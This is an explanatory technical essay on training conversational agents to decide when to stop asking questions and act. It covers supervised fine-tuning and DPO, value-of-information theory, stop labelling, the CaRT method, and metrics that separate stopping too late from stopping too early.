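# Preference optimisation after supervised fine-tuning for agents that decide when to end a conversation

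## The choice between asking and stopping, and the two stages of training

Some conversational agents must gather information before they can act. A symptom checker questions a patient before naming a likely condition, and a customer-service agent questions a caller before changing an order. After each reply, the agent must either ask another question or stop and act on what it has. One way to teach a language model to make this choice is to train it in two stages. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce examples of good decisions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of decisions in which one is better than the other.

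Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a medicine assistant at Alibaba that thousands of people consult every day. Their paper, *Grounded in Reality*, explains the training with a case like the following. A 35-year-old man tells a pharmacy's online assistant that he has had a cold for two days. The assistant asks whether he has a fever. He does, so it asks for his temperature, and then whether he has a cough. The fever and cough questions could come in either order, but the temperature question makes sense only after the man has said that he has a fever. The assistant must then decide whether it knows enough to recommend an over-the-counter medicine. If it recommends something after one answer, it may miss a high temperature, but if it asks fifteen questions about a cold, it will lose the customer. The pharmacists whose dialogues served as training data tended to finish in three to five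 turns.

The *state* is everything available to the agent when it chooses an action: the task, the conversation so far and any evidence it has found, such as a patient's record. The *policy* is the trained model, treated as a rule that maps the state to a next action. That action is either a question or the *stop action*, the output that ends the questioning. The stop action is different from the end-of-message token, which a language model produces after every message, including questions.

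Designs differ in how much they leave to the policy. Wei and colleagues trained an assistant that produces a question and a label, CONTINUE or STOP, at every turn. In the medical diagnosis system described in *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the policy chooses only whether to continue or terminate. A separate model writes the questions and another gives the diagnosis, so the policy can learn when to stop but not what to say to the patient.

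### When another question is worth asking

The rule for stopping comes from decision theory, where Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966) worked out the value of information. An agent should ask as long as some question's expected gain outweighs its burden on the user, and otherwise stop. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language-model agents.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the man has an ordinary cold, for which a decongestant is right, and a 20% chance that he has something a doctor should see. Good advice scores 10 points and bad advice scores 0. If the assistant stops now, it recommends the decongestant, with an expected score of 8. If asking about his temperature would settle the matter, the expected score rises to 10. The question is therefore worth 2 points, and the assistant should ask it if the trouble to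 the man is less than that. Asking whether he sleeps badly would move the 80% to 75% or 85%, with equal chances. The decongestant would remain the best advice in both cases, so the expected score would still be 8 and the question is worth nothing, even though the assistant would learn something from it.

In symbols, let $b(\theta)$ be the probability that the agent assigns to each possible truth $\theta$ (here, each condition the man might have), and $U(\theta,a)$ the worth of a final action $a$ when $\theta$ is true. The value of acting now is

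$$V(b)=\max_{a}\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

A question $q$ may bring an answer $y$, after which the agent's probabilities become $b_y$. The value of the question is the average of what the agent could then achieve, less what it can achieve already:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_{y} p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b).$$

With a cost $c$ per question, the agent stops when $\mathrm{VoI}(q)-c$ is zero or less for every question it could ask.

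$U$ reflects the stakes. If good advice were worth 1 point instead of 10, the temperature question would be worth 0.2, and a half-point penalty for asking it would rule it out. Dong and colleagues included this contrast in their tests by awarding 1 point for correctly guessing an animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis. A simpler policy, common in practice, asks until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold. It ignores these differences in stakes, and it keeps asking when the model is unsure between two conditions that call for the same medicine. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a gate relying only on the probability of a need and a fixed threshold need not be optimal, unless the value of acting rises steadily with that probability and the other features of the action are held constant or properly averaged out.

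The rule of Dong and colleagues looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too soon. "Do you have a fever?" might change nothing by itself, if the assistant would recommend the same decongestant for a mild fever as for none. But the answer opens the way to the question about temperature, which may well change the advice. A full treatment has to count the value of later turns. Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, write it as

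$$V_t(s)=\max\bigl(q_t,\; w_t+\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s]\bigr).$$

Here $s$ is the state at turn $t$, $q_t$ (which earlier denoted a question) is the reward for ending the conversation now, and $w_t$ is the reward for waiting one more turn, which is negative when time costs money. The remaining term is the expected value of the next state, assuming the agent chooses well from there on. The agent ends the conversation when $q_t$ is larger than the sum of $w_t$ and this expected value.

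Nobody can solve this equation directly for conversations, because the number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with their length. Dong and colleagues approximate the one-step version during the conversation by having a language model estimate the probabilities and simulate the user's answers. They allow only closed questions to limit the number of possible answers. The alternative is to train the policy to make the right choice without the calculation.

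That requires an objective to train towards. Liu and colleagues use a discounted reward. If $\tau$ stands for the turn at which the policy $\pi$ terminates, the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{\tau}\,r(x,y_{\tau})\bigr].$$

Here $x$ is a problem, such as a patient with an unknown illness, $y_{\tau}$ is the final answer available at turn $\tau$, and $r(x,y_{\tau})$ is the reward for that answer, for instance 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The conversation has a maximum length, and a policy that never terminates within it receives no reward. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the problems in the training collection, the patient's replies and the policy's own choices. The discount $\gamma$ is above 0 and at most 1, and when it is below 1 it reduces the reward a little with every turn. The policy receives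 its reward once, when it terminates, so a good question is rewarded only through the answer it later makes possible.

The discount replaces the fixed cost $c$. With $\gamma=0.95$, an agent that would be right 60% of the time if it stopped now should ask one more question only if the answer will raise that above 63%. At 90%, the answer has to raise it to nearly 95%. The required improvement therefore grows with the agent's current chance of being right, whereas under a fixed cost it stays the same. With $\gamma=1$ there is no penalty for asking, but the longest conversation may still not be the best one. Liu and colleagues point out that additional text can lead a language model to focus on something irrelevant and give a worse final answer.

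An agent may also end a conversation that is not worth continuing, such as a sales call that will probably not lead to a sale. Some assistants can end a conversation because the user is abusive, which has little to do with information. Below, "stopping" means that the agent stops because it knows enough, except where sales calls are discussed.

### What each stage of training uses

A training example for SFT consists of a state and the output the trainers want. One example might be the pharmacy conversation up to the man's temperature, followed by the question about a cough. Another might be the conversation after every question has been answered, followed by the stop action. Training raises the model's probability of producing the wanted output, token by token. Researchers also call this imitation. The data contain no bad decisions, so training discourages them only indirectly, as other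 outputs lose the probability that the wanted one gains.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a policy on examples that each contain a state and two outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen *reference model*. The method aims to satisfy the preferences while keeping the policy close to the reference, and a coefficient, $\beta$, sets how strongly it holds the policy there. Earlier methods pursued the same aim in two steps, first fitting a separate model to score outputs and then using reinforcement learning to raise the scores. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a simple classification loss on the pairs could replace both steps.

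Preference pairs for an agent that asks questions come in two forms. A *question pair* compares two questions in the same state. For example, once the agent knows the man has a fever, "What is your temperature?" is preferred to "What do you do for a living?" A *stop contrast* compares asking with stopping in the same state. While his temperature is still unknown, for instance, any sensible question is preferred to stopping with a recommendation.

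DPO usually follows SFT because the reference model should match the source of the preference pairs. In the standard procedure, the SFT model generates both outputs of each pair, somebody labels the better one, and the same model then serves as the reference. The comparisons therefore cover outputs the model is likely to produce. When trainers have pairs but not the SFT model that produced them, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training a stand-in on the preferred outputs alone. This is also a form of SFT, and it reduces the mismatch between the reference and the source of the pairs. An agent also has to produce a recognisable stop action before anyone can compare its stops with its questions, and imitating examples during SFT is a direct way to teach it one.

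The reason to add DPO, rather than collect more examples for SFT, is that DPO can learn from comparisons even when there is no good response to imitate. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) make a stronger version of this point about stopping. In some states the agent still lacks something it needs, but none of the questions sampled from the model is good enough to imitate, so SFT has no example to train on. A preference pair can still record that asking is better than stopping, without implying that the question is good. Levy and colleagues therefore train their agent by imitation, then by DPO on question pairs, and finally by DPO on question pairs and stop contrasts together.

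### Two rates for stopping

Judging whether an agent stops at the right time depends on knowing the task's *required evidence*, the information the agent needs to complete the task correctly. For the man with a cold, this might be his fever, his temperature and his cough. Levy and colleagues take the required evidence from question-answering benchmarks that list the facts behind each answer. In most of their experiments, the agent's questions are search queries over a small set of paragraphs, and no user has to reply.

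If we know what evidence is required, we can group decisions by whether the agent has all of it. Among decisions made with all the required evidence, the *stop-when-done rate* is the share in which the agent stops. Among decisions made with some of it missing, the *ask-when-not-done rate* is the share in which the agent asks.

Suppose an agent has all the information it needs after its third question, but asks five questions before it stops. It makes six decisions, five to ask and one to stop.

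| Decision | Questions asked so far | Required evidence complete | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no | asks |
| 2 | 1 | no | asks |
| 3 | 2 | no | asks |
| 4 | 3 | yes | asks |
| 5 | 4 | yes | asks |
| 6 | 5 | yes | stops |

The agent makes three decisions before the evidence is complete and asks at all three, so its ask-when-not-done rate is 100%. It makes three more after that point and stops at one, so its stop-when-done rate is 33%.

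A score for the whole conversation would miss the fault, because the agent found everything, presumably gave the right answer, and was correct to stop when it finally did. An agent that stopped straight after the third question would get the same score. Levy and colleagues observe that even a run with six superfluous questions would look perfect if one scored only its last decision. Pooling the agent's six decisions into a single accuracy figure is little better, because the result, four out of six, doesn't show whether the agent stops too late or too early.

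Using turns from recorded pharmacist dialogues, Wei and colleagues measured separately how often a model continues when it should and how often it stops when it should. Off-the-shelf Qwen2.5-7B continued on 98% of the turns where it should have, but stopped on only 16% of the turns where it should have. Its overall accuracy was still 75% because most turns call for another question. When they trained the same model with no reward for the stopping decision, it stopped on only 2% of the turns where it should have, and its overall accuracy was 73%.

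Levy and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in a different model, Qwen3-8B, before any training. On development tasks from the MuSiQue benchmark, it asked at 96.4% of the decisions where evidence was missing and stopped at 15.3% of those where nothing was missing. The two measurements are not strictly comparable, because Wei and colleagues score the model on states that human pharmacists had reached, while Levy and colleagues score each agent on the states its own questions led to. Wei and colleagues also used a language model to infer from the rest of each dialogue what remained to be learned. The similar results still suggest that small models tend to start out asking for too long. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did better in Wei and colleagues' tests but still stopped at only 52% of the turns where it should have.

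Scoring an agent on its own states can leave a rate undefined. If an agent asks one question about the man's cold and then recommends something, it has made both decisions with evidence missing, so its ask-when-not-done rate is 50%. Its stop-when-done rate is undefined because it never reached a state where it had enough evidence. Levy and colleagues therefore report the number of decisions behind each rate. They also count forced stops separately. If the experiment cuts a conversation off at a limit of eight questions, the agent did not choose to stop, so the stop should not count for or against it.

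The two kinds of error also add up differently over a conversation. An agent that asks when it should stop can still stop after the next reply. If it stops at a third of its finished decisions, and the chance is the same each time, it will ask two unnecessary questions on average. Stopping too early ends the conversation, so the agent can't correct the error. If a task needs three questions and the agent asks at 95% of its unfinished decisions, it will ask all three only 86% of the time, and about one conversation in seven will end without the required evidence. A fall of a few points in the ask-when-not-done rate can therefore do more harm than a much larger fall in the stop-when-done rate.

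### Comparing two agents

An agent that asks more questions will usually find more, so it is hard to tell whether its questions are better. Levy and colleagues therefore compare agents in two ways. At *equal spend*, they compare the two agents on each task after the same number of questions, set by whichever agent asked fewer. If one agent asks three questions and the other six, only the first three of the six count. At *own stop*, they compare the agents where each chose to stop, up to the ceiling of eight questions.

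Training can help an agent find more evidence with the same number of questions without increasing the amount it has found when it chooses to stop. On held-out tasks from another benchmark, StrategyQA, the trained agent found 85.5% of the required evidence, against 78.4% for the same model without the training, when both had asked the same number of questions. When each chose when to stop, the figures were 86.4% and 87.6%, a difference too small to count as real, but the untrained model had asked six questions per task and the trained one three. The training had improved the questions, and the agent used the improvement to finish sooner instead of finding more evidence.

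Cutting a six-question run after the third question gives a fair comparison at equal numbers of questions only if the agent would have asked the same three questions under a limit of three. That holds for Levy and colleagues' agent, which is never given the limit, but not for an agent that is given it and saves its most useful question for last. The same number of questions can also involve different amounts of work. In the search experiments each question triggers one retrieval, but in customer service a single question can trigger several lookups in the store's records, so questions and lookups need separate limits there.

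Equal spend also cannot measure late stopping, because it discards the questions that the slower agent should not have asked. Own stop includes those questions, but it combines question quality with stopping time. An agent that asks poor questions but stops at the right time may gather the same evidence as one that asks good questions but stops too soon, and only the two stopping rates distinguish them.

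## Supervised fine-tuning: teaching the agent a first stopping rule

Before an agent can learn to stop by imitation, somebody has to decide where each example conversation should have ended. The transcript contains the questions but often not the right stopping point, and the agent learns any error in that decision as part of its first stopping rule.

### Where stop labels come from

The easiest label to collect is the point at which an expert stopped. A pharmacy that keeps transcripts can label the last turn of each one "stop" and every earlier turn "ask". An agent trained on these labels learns the experts' habits along with their skill. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherited the pharmacists' preference for short conversations. They suggest penalising any dialogue that ends without a critical safety question, such as one about allergies, even where the pharmacist left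 it out.

Salespeople seem to make the opposite mistake and give up too late. Manzoor and colleagues studied 11,627 calls in which a European telecommunications firm offered its mobile customers a new electricity supplier. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict from the first minute whether a call would fail, and ranked held-out calls by that risk. The riskiest 60% produced no sales, yet salespeople spent 55 hours on them. The phrase that best predicted that a salesperson would give up was "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), which came up in the first minute of only 7.4% of the failed calls. An agent trained on the salespeople's stopping points would probably also learn to wait for that phrase.

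Trainers can also infer the label from the rest of the conversation. Wei and colleagues have a language model read each turn of a successful dialogue and everything after it, then list the critical facts the user has yet to reveal. If the list is empty, the label is STOP. The last turn is always labelled STOP. Suppose the pharmacist already knows about the man's fever, temperature and cough, then asks two more questions that reveal nothing useful. The label becomes STOP before those two questions, so the agent doesn't learn to ask them. But the method can't correct a pharmacist who stops too soon, because a fact that nobody asked about doesn't appear later in the transcript.

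These labels require one reading by a large model per turn. Wei and colleagues call this model a "noisy oracle" and tune its instructions using a small set of examples that people have checked. One error they guard against is listing facts that experts ask nearly everyone about, such as whether a patient is pregnant. An agent trained to pursue those facts could ask about pregnancy in every conversation.

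If the outcome of a conversation is on record, it can supply the label instead. Manzoor and colleagues calculate which quitting time would have earned the most for each past call, given the result and the cost of the salesperson's time. For a failed call, the best time to quit is always the first opportunity. For a sale, it is best to stay on the line, unless the call took so long that the time cost more than the sale was worth. These labels depend on the outcome, which nobody knew during the call. Thirty seconds in, a call that will fail can look just like one that will succeed. Training averages over such calls, so the model's probability of quitting should follow the risk of failure, and a threshold then turns that probability into a decision.

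They also label every later moment of a failed call "quit". Without those examples, the training data would contain only calls that ended at the best time, and the agent might not quit if it had already waited too long.

Manzoor and colleagues tested their agent on 2,438 held-out calls. When it could quit after 60 or 90 seconds, it cut total calling time by 36% and lost 4 of 132 sales (2, according to the paper's introduction). When it could also quit after 30 seconds, it cut the time by 54% but lost 22 sales. The researchers still expect a net gain in sales of 33% without the 30-second option and 37% with it, assuming that salespeople would spend the saved time on new calls that succeed as often as the old ones. In a different campaign six months later, the expected gains were 10% and 16%.

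The calculation works for sales calls because the agent only listens. Its waiting doesn't affect the call, so the recording already shows what would have happened if it had waited. When an assistant chooses its own questions, the recording doesn't show what would have happened if it had asked a different one.

For a diagnosis, trainers can estimate the outcome at every turn by asking a model for its answer at that point and checking whether it is right. This requires problems with known answers. Labelling a point "stop" once the model's answer has settled avoids that requirement, but the settled answer may be wrong. *Settle* (2026), which trains models to stop reasoning at the right time, compares the two approaches. Labelling by agreement with the model's own final answer put "stop" on 689 positions where the model was consistently wrong, whereas labelling by the reference answer put "stop"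 only where the model was right and stayed right.

### CaRT: two conversations that differ in one question

Liu and colleagues build their method, Counterfactuals and Reasoning for Termination (CaRT), on success rates of this kind. They start with simulated conversations on 1,233 diagnosis problems from two collections of medical examination questions (their appendix counts 1,133 training problems after filtering). GPT-4o plays the doctor, and GPT-4 or GPT-4o plays the patient from a written case. The problems are moderately difficult. A diagnostic model gets each one right at least 20% of the time with the full case, and less than 40% of the time with only the opening symptoms.

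In *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support*, Liu and Gottron cut each conversation after every question and answer, and have Llama-3.1-8B diagnose the patient 50 times from the conversation up to that point. The share of correct diagnoses is the success rate at that turn. A conversation with ten questions therefore requires 500 diagnoses, and a model also has to judge whether each one names the right disease. Liu and Gottron present this automatic labelling as a replacement for expensive human annotation.

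The labels are specific to the model that makes the diagnoses. A stronger model might need two fewer questions, so the right stopping point would come earlier. The labels are also somewhat noisy, because a success rate estimated from 50 attempts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the true rate is 50%.

Liu and colleagues then find a turn at which a single question and answer raise the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, say from 20% to 75%. They replace that question with a new one written by GPT-4o, measure the success rate again, and repeat until the rate falls below 30%. They label the original conversation "terminate" and the altered one "continue".

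Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who has chest pain, trouble breathing, nausea and tingling arms. In the original conversation, the doctor asks about stress, and the patient describes episodes of a racing heart and a terror of dying. The diagnosis is a panic attack, and the agent should end the conversation. In the altered version, the doctor instead asks about respiratory disease in the family. The patient reports none, and the agent should continue. Both conversations have the same number of questions and end with a clear answer, so the agent can tell them apart only by what the patient said.

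A real doctor would be unlikely to stop there with a patient who has chest pain. The success rate measures only how often the diagnosis matches the answer on file, so missing a heart attack counts the same as any other mistake.

The pairs total about 1,950 conversations. Liu and colleagues then add earlier, unfinished portions of conversations, labelled "continue", until 80% of the 4,780 examples have that label. GPT-4o writes an explanation for each decision, and the agent is trained to produce an explanation before it decides. GPT-4o is given the decision first, so its explanation is a justification after the fact and may not be sound. A sample explanation for the panic attack cites the absence of cardiac risk factors, although nobody asks about them in the accompanying conversation. That conversation is simplified, so the question may have been left out.

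### What the contrasts and the explanations contributed

For the medical tests, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to decide when to stop, while the separate questioning model produced conversations of 20 questions each. Every version of the stopping model read the same conversations, one question at a time, until it chose to stop, so their results differed only because of when they stopped. Liu and colleagues compared their trained model with the same model before training and with a version trained by plain SFT on the same number of examples, drawn uniformly from the conversations.

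A model that waits longer usually has a higher success rate, so Liu and colleagues also compared each model with a fixed rule. If a model stopped after seven questions on average, the rule stopped after seven every time. A model that beats its rule is choosing well which conversations to end early.

On new problems like those in training, CaRT beat its fixed rule, which stops after a set number of questions, by the widest margin. The untrained model and plain SFT did about as well as their fixed rules, so choosing when to stop gained them almost nothing. CaRT also stopped most often exactly where the success rate jumped, though only 51 test conversations had such a jump. On dermatology cases, which were not in the training data, CaRT still beat its fixed rule, but by less, while the other two did worse than theirs.

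Liu and colleagues plot these success rates but don't tabulate them. They also removed test conversations in which the success rate never reached 10%, so the results don't cover patients whose answers never provide enough information. They presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop, and the appendix still has a placeholder where evidence about the question-asking model should be.

When they removed parts of the method, losing the contrasting conversations hurt performance most. The explanations brought a smaller but consistent improvement. Training the model to state its confidence in a diagnosis helped slightly when there were no explanations, but made no significant difference to the full method. The same pattern held when the task was to stop reasoning about a mathematics problem, where a Qwen3-1.7B model trained without the contrasts did worse than its fixed rule.

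One result suggests the opposite. Liu and colleagues took the 51 conversations with a jump, made an altered version of each, and tested whether the models could tell when to terminate. Half of the 102 conversations called for terminating, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Accuracy of its own decisions | Accuracy of a new classifier on its internal representations |
|---|---|---|
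| Untrained | 0.567 | 0.581 |
| Contrasts, no explanations | 0.849 | 0.645 |
| Contrasts and explanations (full CaRT) | 0.663 | 0.774 |

Adding explanations made the decisions much less accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the final layer of the model trained without explanations may overfit to this kind of example, and that writing explanations counteracts this. To test this, they replaced the final layer with a simple classifier, trained it on 70% of the conversations and tested it on the rest. The full method performed better in this test (last column).

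But the rest is only about 31 conversations, and the lead of 0.774 over 0.645 is a difference of four conversations. The 0.849 came from conversations that the model had not seen in training, so memorised examples can't explain it. The model may have learned to spot a replaced question instead of missing information, which would help on this test but much less in ordinary conversations. Or the explanations may sometimes lead the model to the wrong decision. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, but it suggests that a high score on contrasting pairs is not enough to show that an agent will stop well.

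### Conversation length as a false cue

Liu and colleagues tracked each model's probability of ending the conversation through three example conversations. In the untrained model, the probability stayed low however much the patient had revealed. After plain SFT, it rose as the conversation went on, regardless of what the patient had said. When the contrasts were added to the training data, the probability jumped at the turns where the success rate jumped, and adding the explanations made the curve smoother. Three conversations are a small sample, but the larger test is consistent with them. A model that stops based on conversation length should do about as well as one that asks a fixed number of questions, and the plain SFT model did.

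The cue is easy to learn because it works in the training data. Information accumulates over a conversation, so most "terminate" labels come late and most "continue" labels early. An agent that counts questions will get most of them right while ignoring the answers. If most conversations about colds end after four questions, the agent will stop after four even when the man has not given his temperature. The problem is likely to be worse when the experts' conversations are similar in length, as the pharmacists' tended to be.

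The two stopping rates may not reveal the fault. If every test task needs exactly four questions, an agent that always stops after four will score 100% on both. If half the tasks need two questions and half need six, the same agent's stop-when-done rate falls to 33%, and it ends half the conversations without the required evidence. The test tasks therefore need to vary in how many questions they require.

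A stopping rule based on length also did poorly on sales calls. Manzoor and colleagues tried quitting every unsuccessful call at a fixed time, and at every deadline they tested, expected sales were lower than the salespeople achieved on their own.

CaRT reduces the problem by including conversations of the same length with opposite labels. Some length signal remains, because the unfinished portions added later are shorter than the conversations they come from. Trainers who write their own examples can also vary the stopping point. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) describes an agent that clarifies a research request by consulting stored memory or asking the user. Its SFT examples vary in available evidence and stopping condition. Some stop when the agent has covered every item it needs, and others stop at a sampled point. This variation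 should make length a less reliable cue, though examples that stop with items still missing may teach the agent to stop too soon.

Liu and colleagues trained CaRT further with reinforcement learning, giving the model +1 for each decision to terminate when its success rate was at least 50% or to continue when it was lower, and −1 otherwise. The model performed well on the medical problems but tended to ask more questions. In mathematics, it reasoned for slightly longer and did no better.

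They don't explain the change, but the reward may be part of the reason. The training examples were the same ones, and about 80% of them called for continuing. A model that always continued would be right on about 80% and wrong on 20%, for an average reward of about 0.6. The reward also doesn't penalise extra questions.

### Contrast without a preference loss

CaRT uses paired data, as preference training does, but it trains with ordinary SFT on each conversation as a separate example. Its pairs contrast two states that call for different actions, whereas a stop contrast compares two actions in the same state.

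An agent can therefore learn to base its stopping decision on what it knows without a preference loss, provided its examples include states that look alike but need different decisions. The choice in CaRT is also unusually simple, because there are only two possible decisions and making the right one more probable makes the wrong one less probable. Liu and colleagues didn't train a DPO version on the same conversations, so a preference loss might still have done better.

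The case for DPO is stronger when the agent has to write its own questions. In CaRT, another model supplies the question, so any unfinished conversation can be labelled "continue". Levy and colleagues' agent writes its own questions, and they had to leave 24,538 unfinished states out of their imitation data because none had a good enough question. DPO can still use such states in stop contrasts.

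### What the SFT model needs before DPO

An SFT model that will serve as a DPO reference has to produce both questions and stop actions often enough for trainers to compare them. If trainers sample pairs from a model that always stops after four questions, they will get no examples of a useful fifth question, and if the model almost never stops, they will have few of its stops to label. Its questions also need some variety, because trainers can't choose a preferred question from identical samples.

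After supervised fine-tuning, the agent's decision to stop should already depend on what the user has said. DPO keeps the policy near the reference model, so if the agent has learned to stop after a certain number of questions, that habit may survive in states that the preference pairs don't cover. Conversations of equal length that need opposite decisions test for this habit directly. So do tasks that need different numbers of questions, which also avoid the risk that the model has merely learned to recognise an altered conversation.

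SFT can make the agent's questions worse while improving its stopping, so the questions are worth checking too. In Wei and colleagues' tests, plain SFT raised the 7B model's share of correct stops from 16% to 74%, but the average score of its questions fell from 0.50 to 0.40. The model should also still ask reliably while evidence is missing. If it stops too readily, the conversations it generates for the preference data will end early, and the pairs will lack the later states, where a good follow-up question matters most.

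## Building preference pairs for questions and for stopping

Once the SFT model can produce both questions and stop actions, trainers need pairs of outputs in which one is better than the other. They first decide whether to compare two questions, a question with a stop action, or two whole conversations. They can sample the outputs from the SFT model, have a stronger model write them, or take one output in each pair from experts, as Wei and colleagues did when they paired pharmacists' outputs with a base model's. To rank the outputs, trainers can have a person or a model judge the wording, or they can continue the conversation and see what happens.

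### Forking a conversation

Trainers can *fork* a conversation to find out where a different question would have led. They take one recorded state, sample several questions there, and continue the conversation from each until the agent stops or reaches a limit. Then they rank the questions by what followed. The new questions need answers, so forking requires a simulated user or a collection of documents to search.

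Levy and colleagues sample eight questions at each forked state and continue from each one with the policy that produced the original run. They rank the questions first by whether the resulting run answered the task correctly, then by how soon the agent had all the required evidence, and then by how much evidence each turn added. Correctness decides only 6% of the training pairs, so the labels mostly reflect how quickly the agent found evidence.

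Suppose the man with a cold has just said that he has a fever. The agent still needs to know his temperature and whether he has a cough. Trainers sample four questions and continue the conversation from each.

| Question at the fork | What the agent does next | Required evidence complete after | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "What is your temperature?" | asks about a cough, stops | 2 questions | right |
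| B. "Do you have a cough?" | asks his temperature, stops | 2 questions | right |
| C. "What do you do for a living?" | asks his temperature, asks about a cough, stops | 3 questions | right |
| D. "Are you sleeping badly?" | asks about a cough, stops | never | wrong |

Four candidates make six possible pairs. A and B tie, so that pair drops out. The other five are A over C, B over C, A over D, B over D and C over D. The first four are useful, but C over D is due to chance. Neither question helped, and D came last only because the agent later stopped without asking for the man's temperature. Training on this pair would penalise the question about sleep for that mistake. Continuing from each question several times and averaging the results would make such chance rankings rarer, but would take more compute.

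The agent can't learn when to stop from these five pairs, because both sides of every pair are questions. It could rank all four questions correctly and still stop immediately or never stop. Trainers have to add separate pairs that compare asking a question with stopping. "What is your temperature?" is better than stopping, both at the fork and at the point where the agent stopped in D. At the end of A, when the agent has everything it needs, stopping is better than asking how the man sleeps.

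The ranking also depends on the policy that continues the conversation. If that policy never follows "Do you have a fever?" with the question about temperature, the fever question will rank no higher than a useless one.

### Why both outputs should share a state

At a fork, the candidates share the same task and conversation so far, and differ only in the question. If trainers instead compared questions put to different patients, the better result might come from the patient's illness or from what the agent already knew. Even at a fork, chance in the user's replies and in the later questions can affect the result.

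DPO also needs a shared state for a mathematical reason. Rafailov and colleagues start from the policy that would best trade off a reward against staying close to the reference model. For that policy $\pi^*$, the reward for an output $a$ in state $s$ is

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s).$$

The first term measures how much more probable the output is under the policy than under the reference. The term $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over everything the model could write, which is impossible in practice. But DPO uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(s)$ cancels when both outputs share a state, though generally not when the states differ.

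### Stop contrasts in both directions

The stop contrasts that Levy and colleagues describe all come from unfinished states, where asking is preferred to stopping. An agent that never stops satisfies all of them, and a model trained only on these contrasts almost never stopped. Trainers also need contrasts from finished states, where stopping is better than asking another question.

Suppose 700 preference pairs favour asking a question and 300 favour stopping. An agent that always asks gets 700 right, and one that always stops gets 300. To get all 1,000 right, an agent has to tell finished conversations from unfinished ones. It might do this by counting turns, so the conversations in both groups should be of similar lengths.

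If trainers know what evidence is required, they can tell directly which option in each pair to prefer. Otherwise, they can include the stop action among the candidates where the conversation branches and subtract a penalty for each question. Without a penalty, stopping is preferred only when further questions make the advice worse or when a tie-breaking rule favours it.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, judge each clarifying question by the answer it leads to. Their agent answers factual questions that may be ambiguous, and it can ask at most one clarifying question before answering. They use this rule because they suspect that people who see only the agent's next turn prefer a complete answer, even one that guesses what the user meant, to a question that leaves the request open.

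The datasets list several acceptable answers to many queries, and each answer represents a user who wanted it. The SFT model proposes six clarifying questions, and another model gives one direct answer. A simulated user replies to each question, and an answering model then gives a final answer. A question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. The direct answer is scored the same way and wins ties.

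For example, a query about "football" might come from three users, only one of whom means American football. A direct answer about American football satisfies one user in three. If a clarifying question leads to the right answer for two of them, the question is preferred. If it works for only one, the two responses tie and the direct answer is preferred. The same procedure therefore produces some pairs that favour asking a question and others that favour stopping with a direct answer.

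Zhang and colleagues tested the ranking itself by training agents that always ask a question, using the same candidate questions but different labels. One set of labels came from a reward model trained on judgements of single turns, and the other came from the simulated conversations. The table shows F1 on 1,960 test queries. F1 falls when the agent misses expected answers or gives wrong ones.

| Training | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b | Gemma-7b |
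|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO, single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO, labels from simulated conversations | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

In this test, judging questions by their consequences clearly produced better questions, but the evidence that it taught the agent when to ask is much weaker. A Llama2 agent that could either ask or answer asked on 12% of queries after SFT and 56% after DPO, and its F1 rose from 21.3 to 24.3. When Zhang and colleagues kept the trained agent's questions and answers but chose at random whether to ask or answer, asking just as often, F1 was still 23.4. Most of the gain therefore came from better or more frequent questions, and less than a point came from choosing when to ask. The agent was somewhat better than chance at recognising unambiguous queries that it could answer correctly straight away (61.9% accuracy against 55.4%).

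The simulated users may also make questions look too valuable. With Llama2, F1 on unambiguous queries was 25.4 for direct answers and 38.3 for the agent that always asked. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help a model find the right answer even when nothing is ambiguous. But the simulated user knows the answer and may reveal part of it. In the evaluation, the researchers count a reply that contains the answer outright as a failure, but this doesn't catch strong hints.

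### Contrasting a question with an answer

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) contrast asking with answering in every initial pair. Their method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), starts from recorded conversations in which each assistant turn is labelled "clarify" or "answer". The recorded turn is the preferred output. A stronger model, Gemini Ultra, writes the rejected output by taking the opposite action. If the assistant asked which year the user meant, the rejected output guesses a year and answers. If the assistant answered, the rejected output asks an unnecessary question.

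During training, the policy also produces its own response in each state. If it takes the wrong action, that response replaces the rejected output. If it takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation until the agent answers. The new exchange becomes the preferred output if the final answer is good and the rejected output if it is bad. When the agent was right to ask but asked a poor question, the resulting pair is therefore closer to a comparison between two questions than to one between asking and stopping.

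Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the method on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables and text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only 50 conversations. The first score in the table measures how well the model chooses between asking and answering, and it gives both actions equal weight although one is much rarer. The second measures the quality of the answers that follow a clarifying question.

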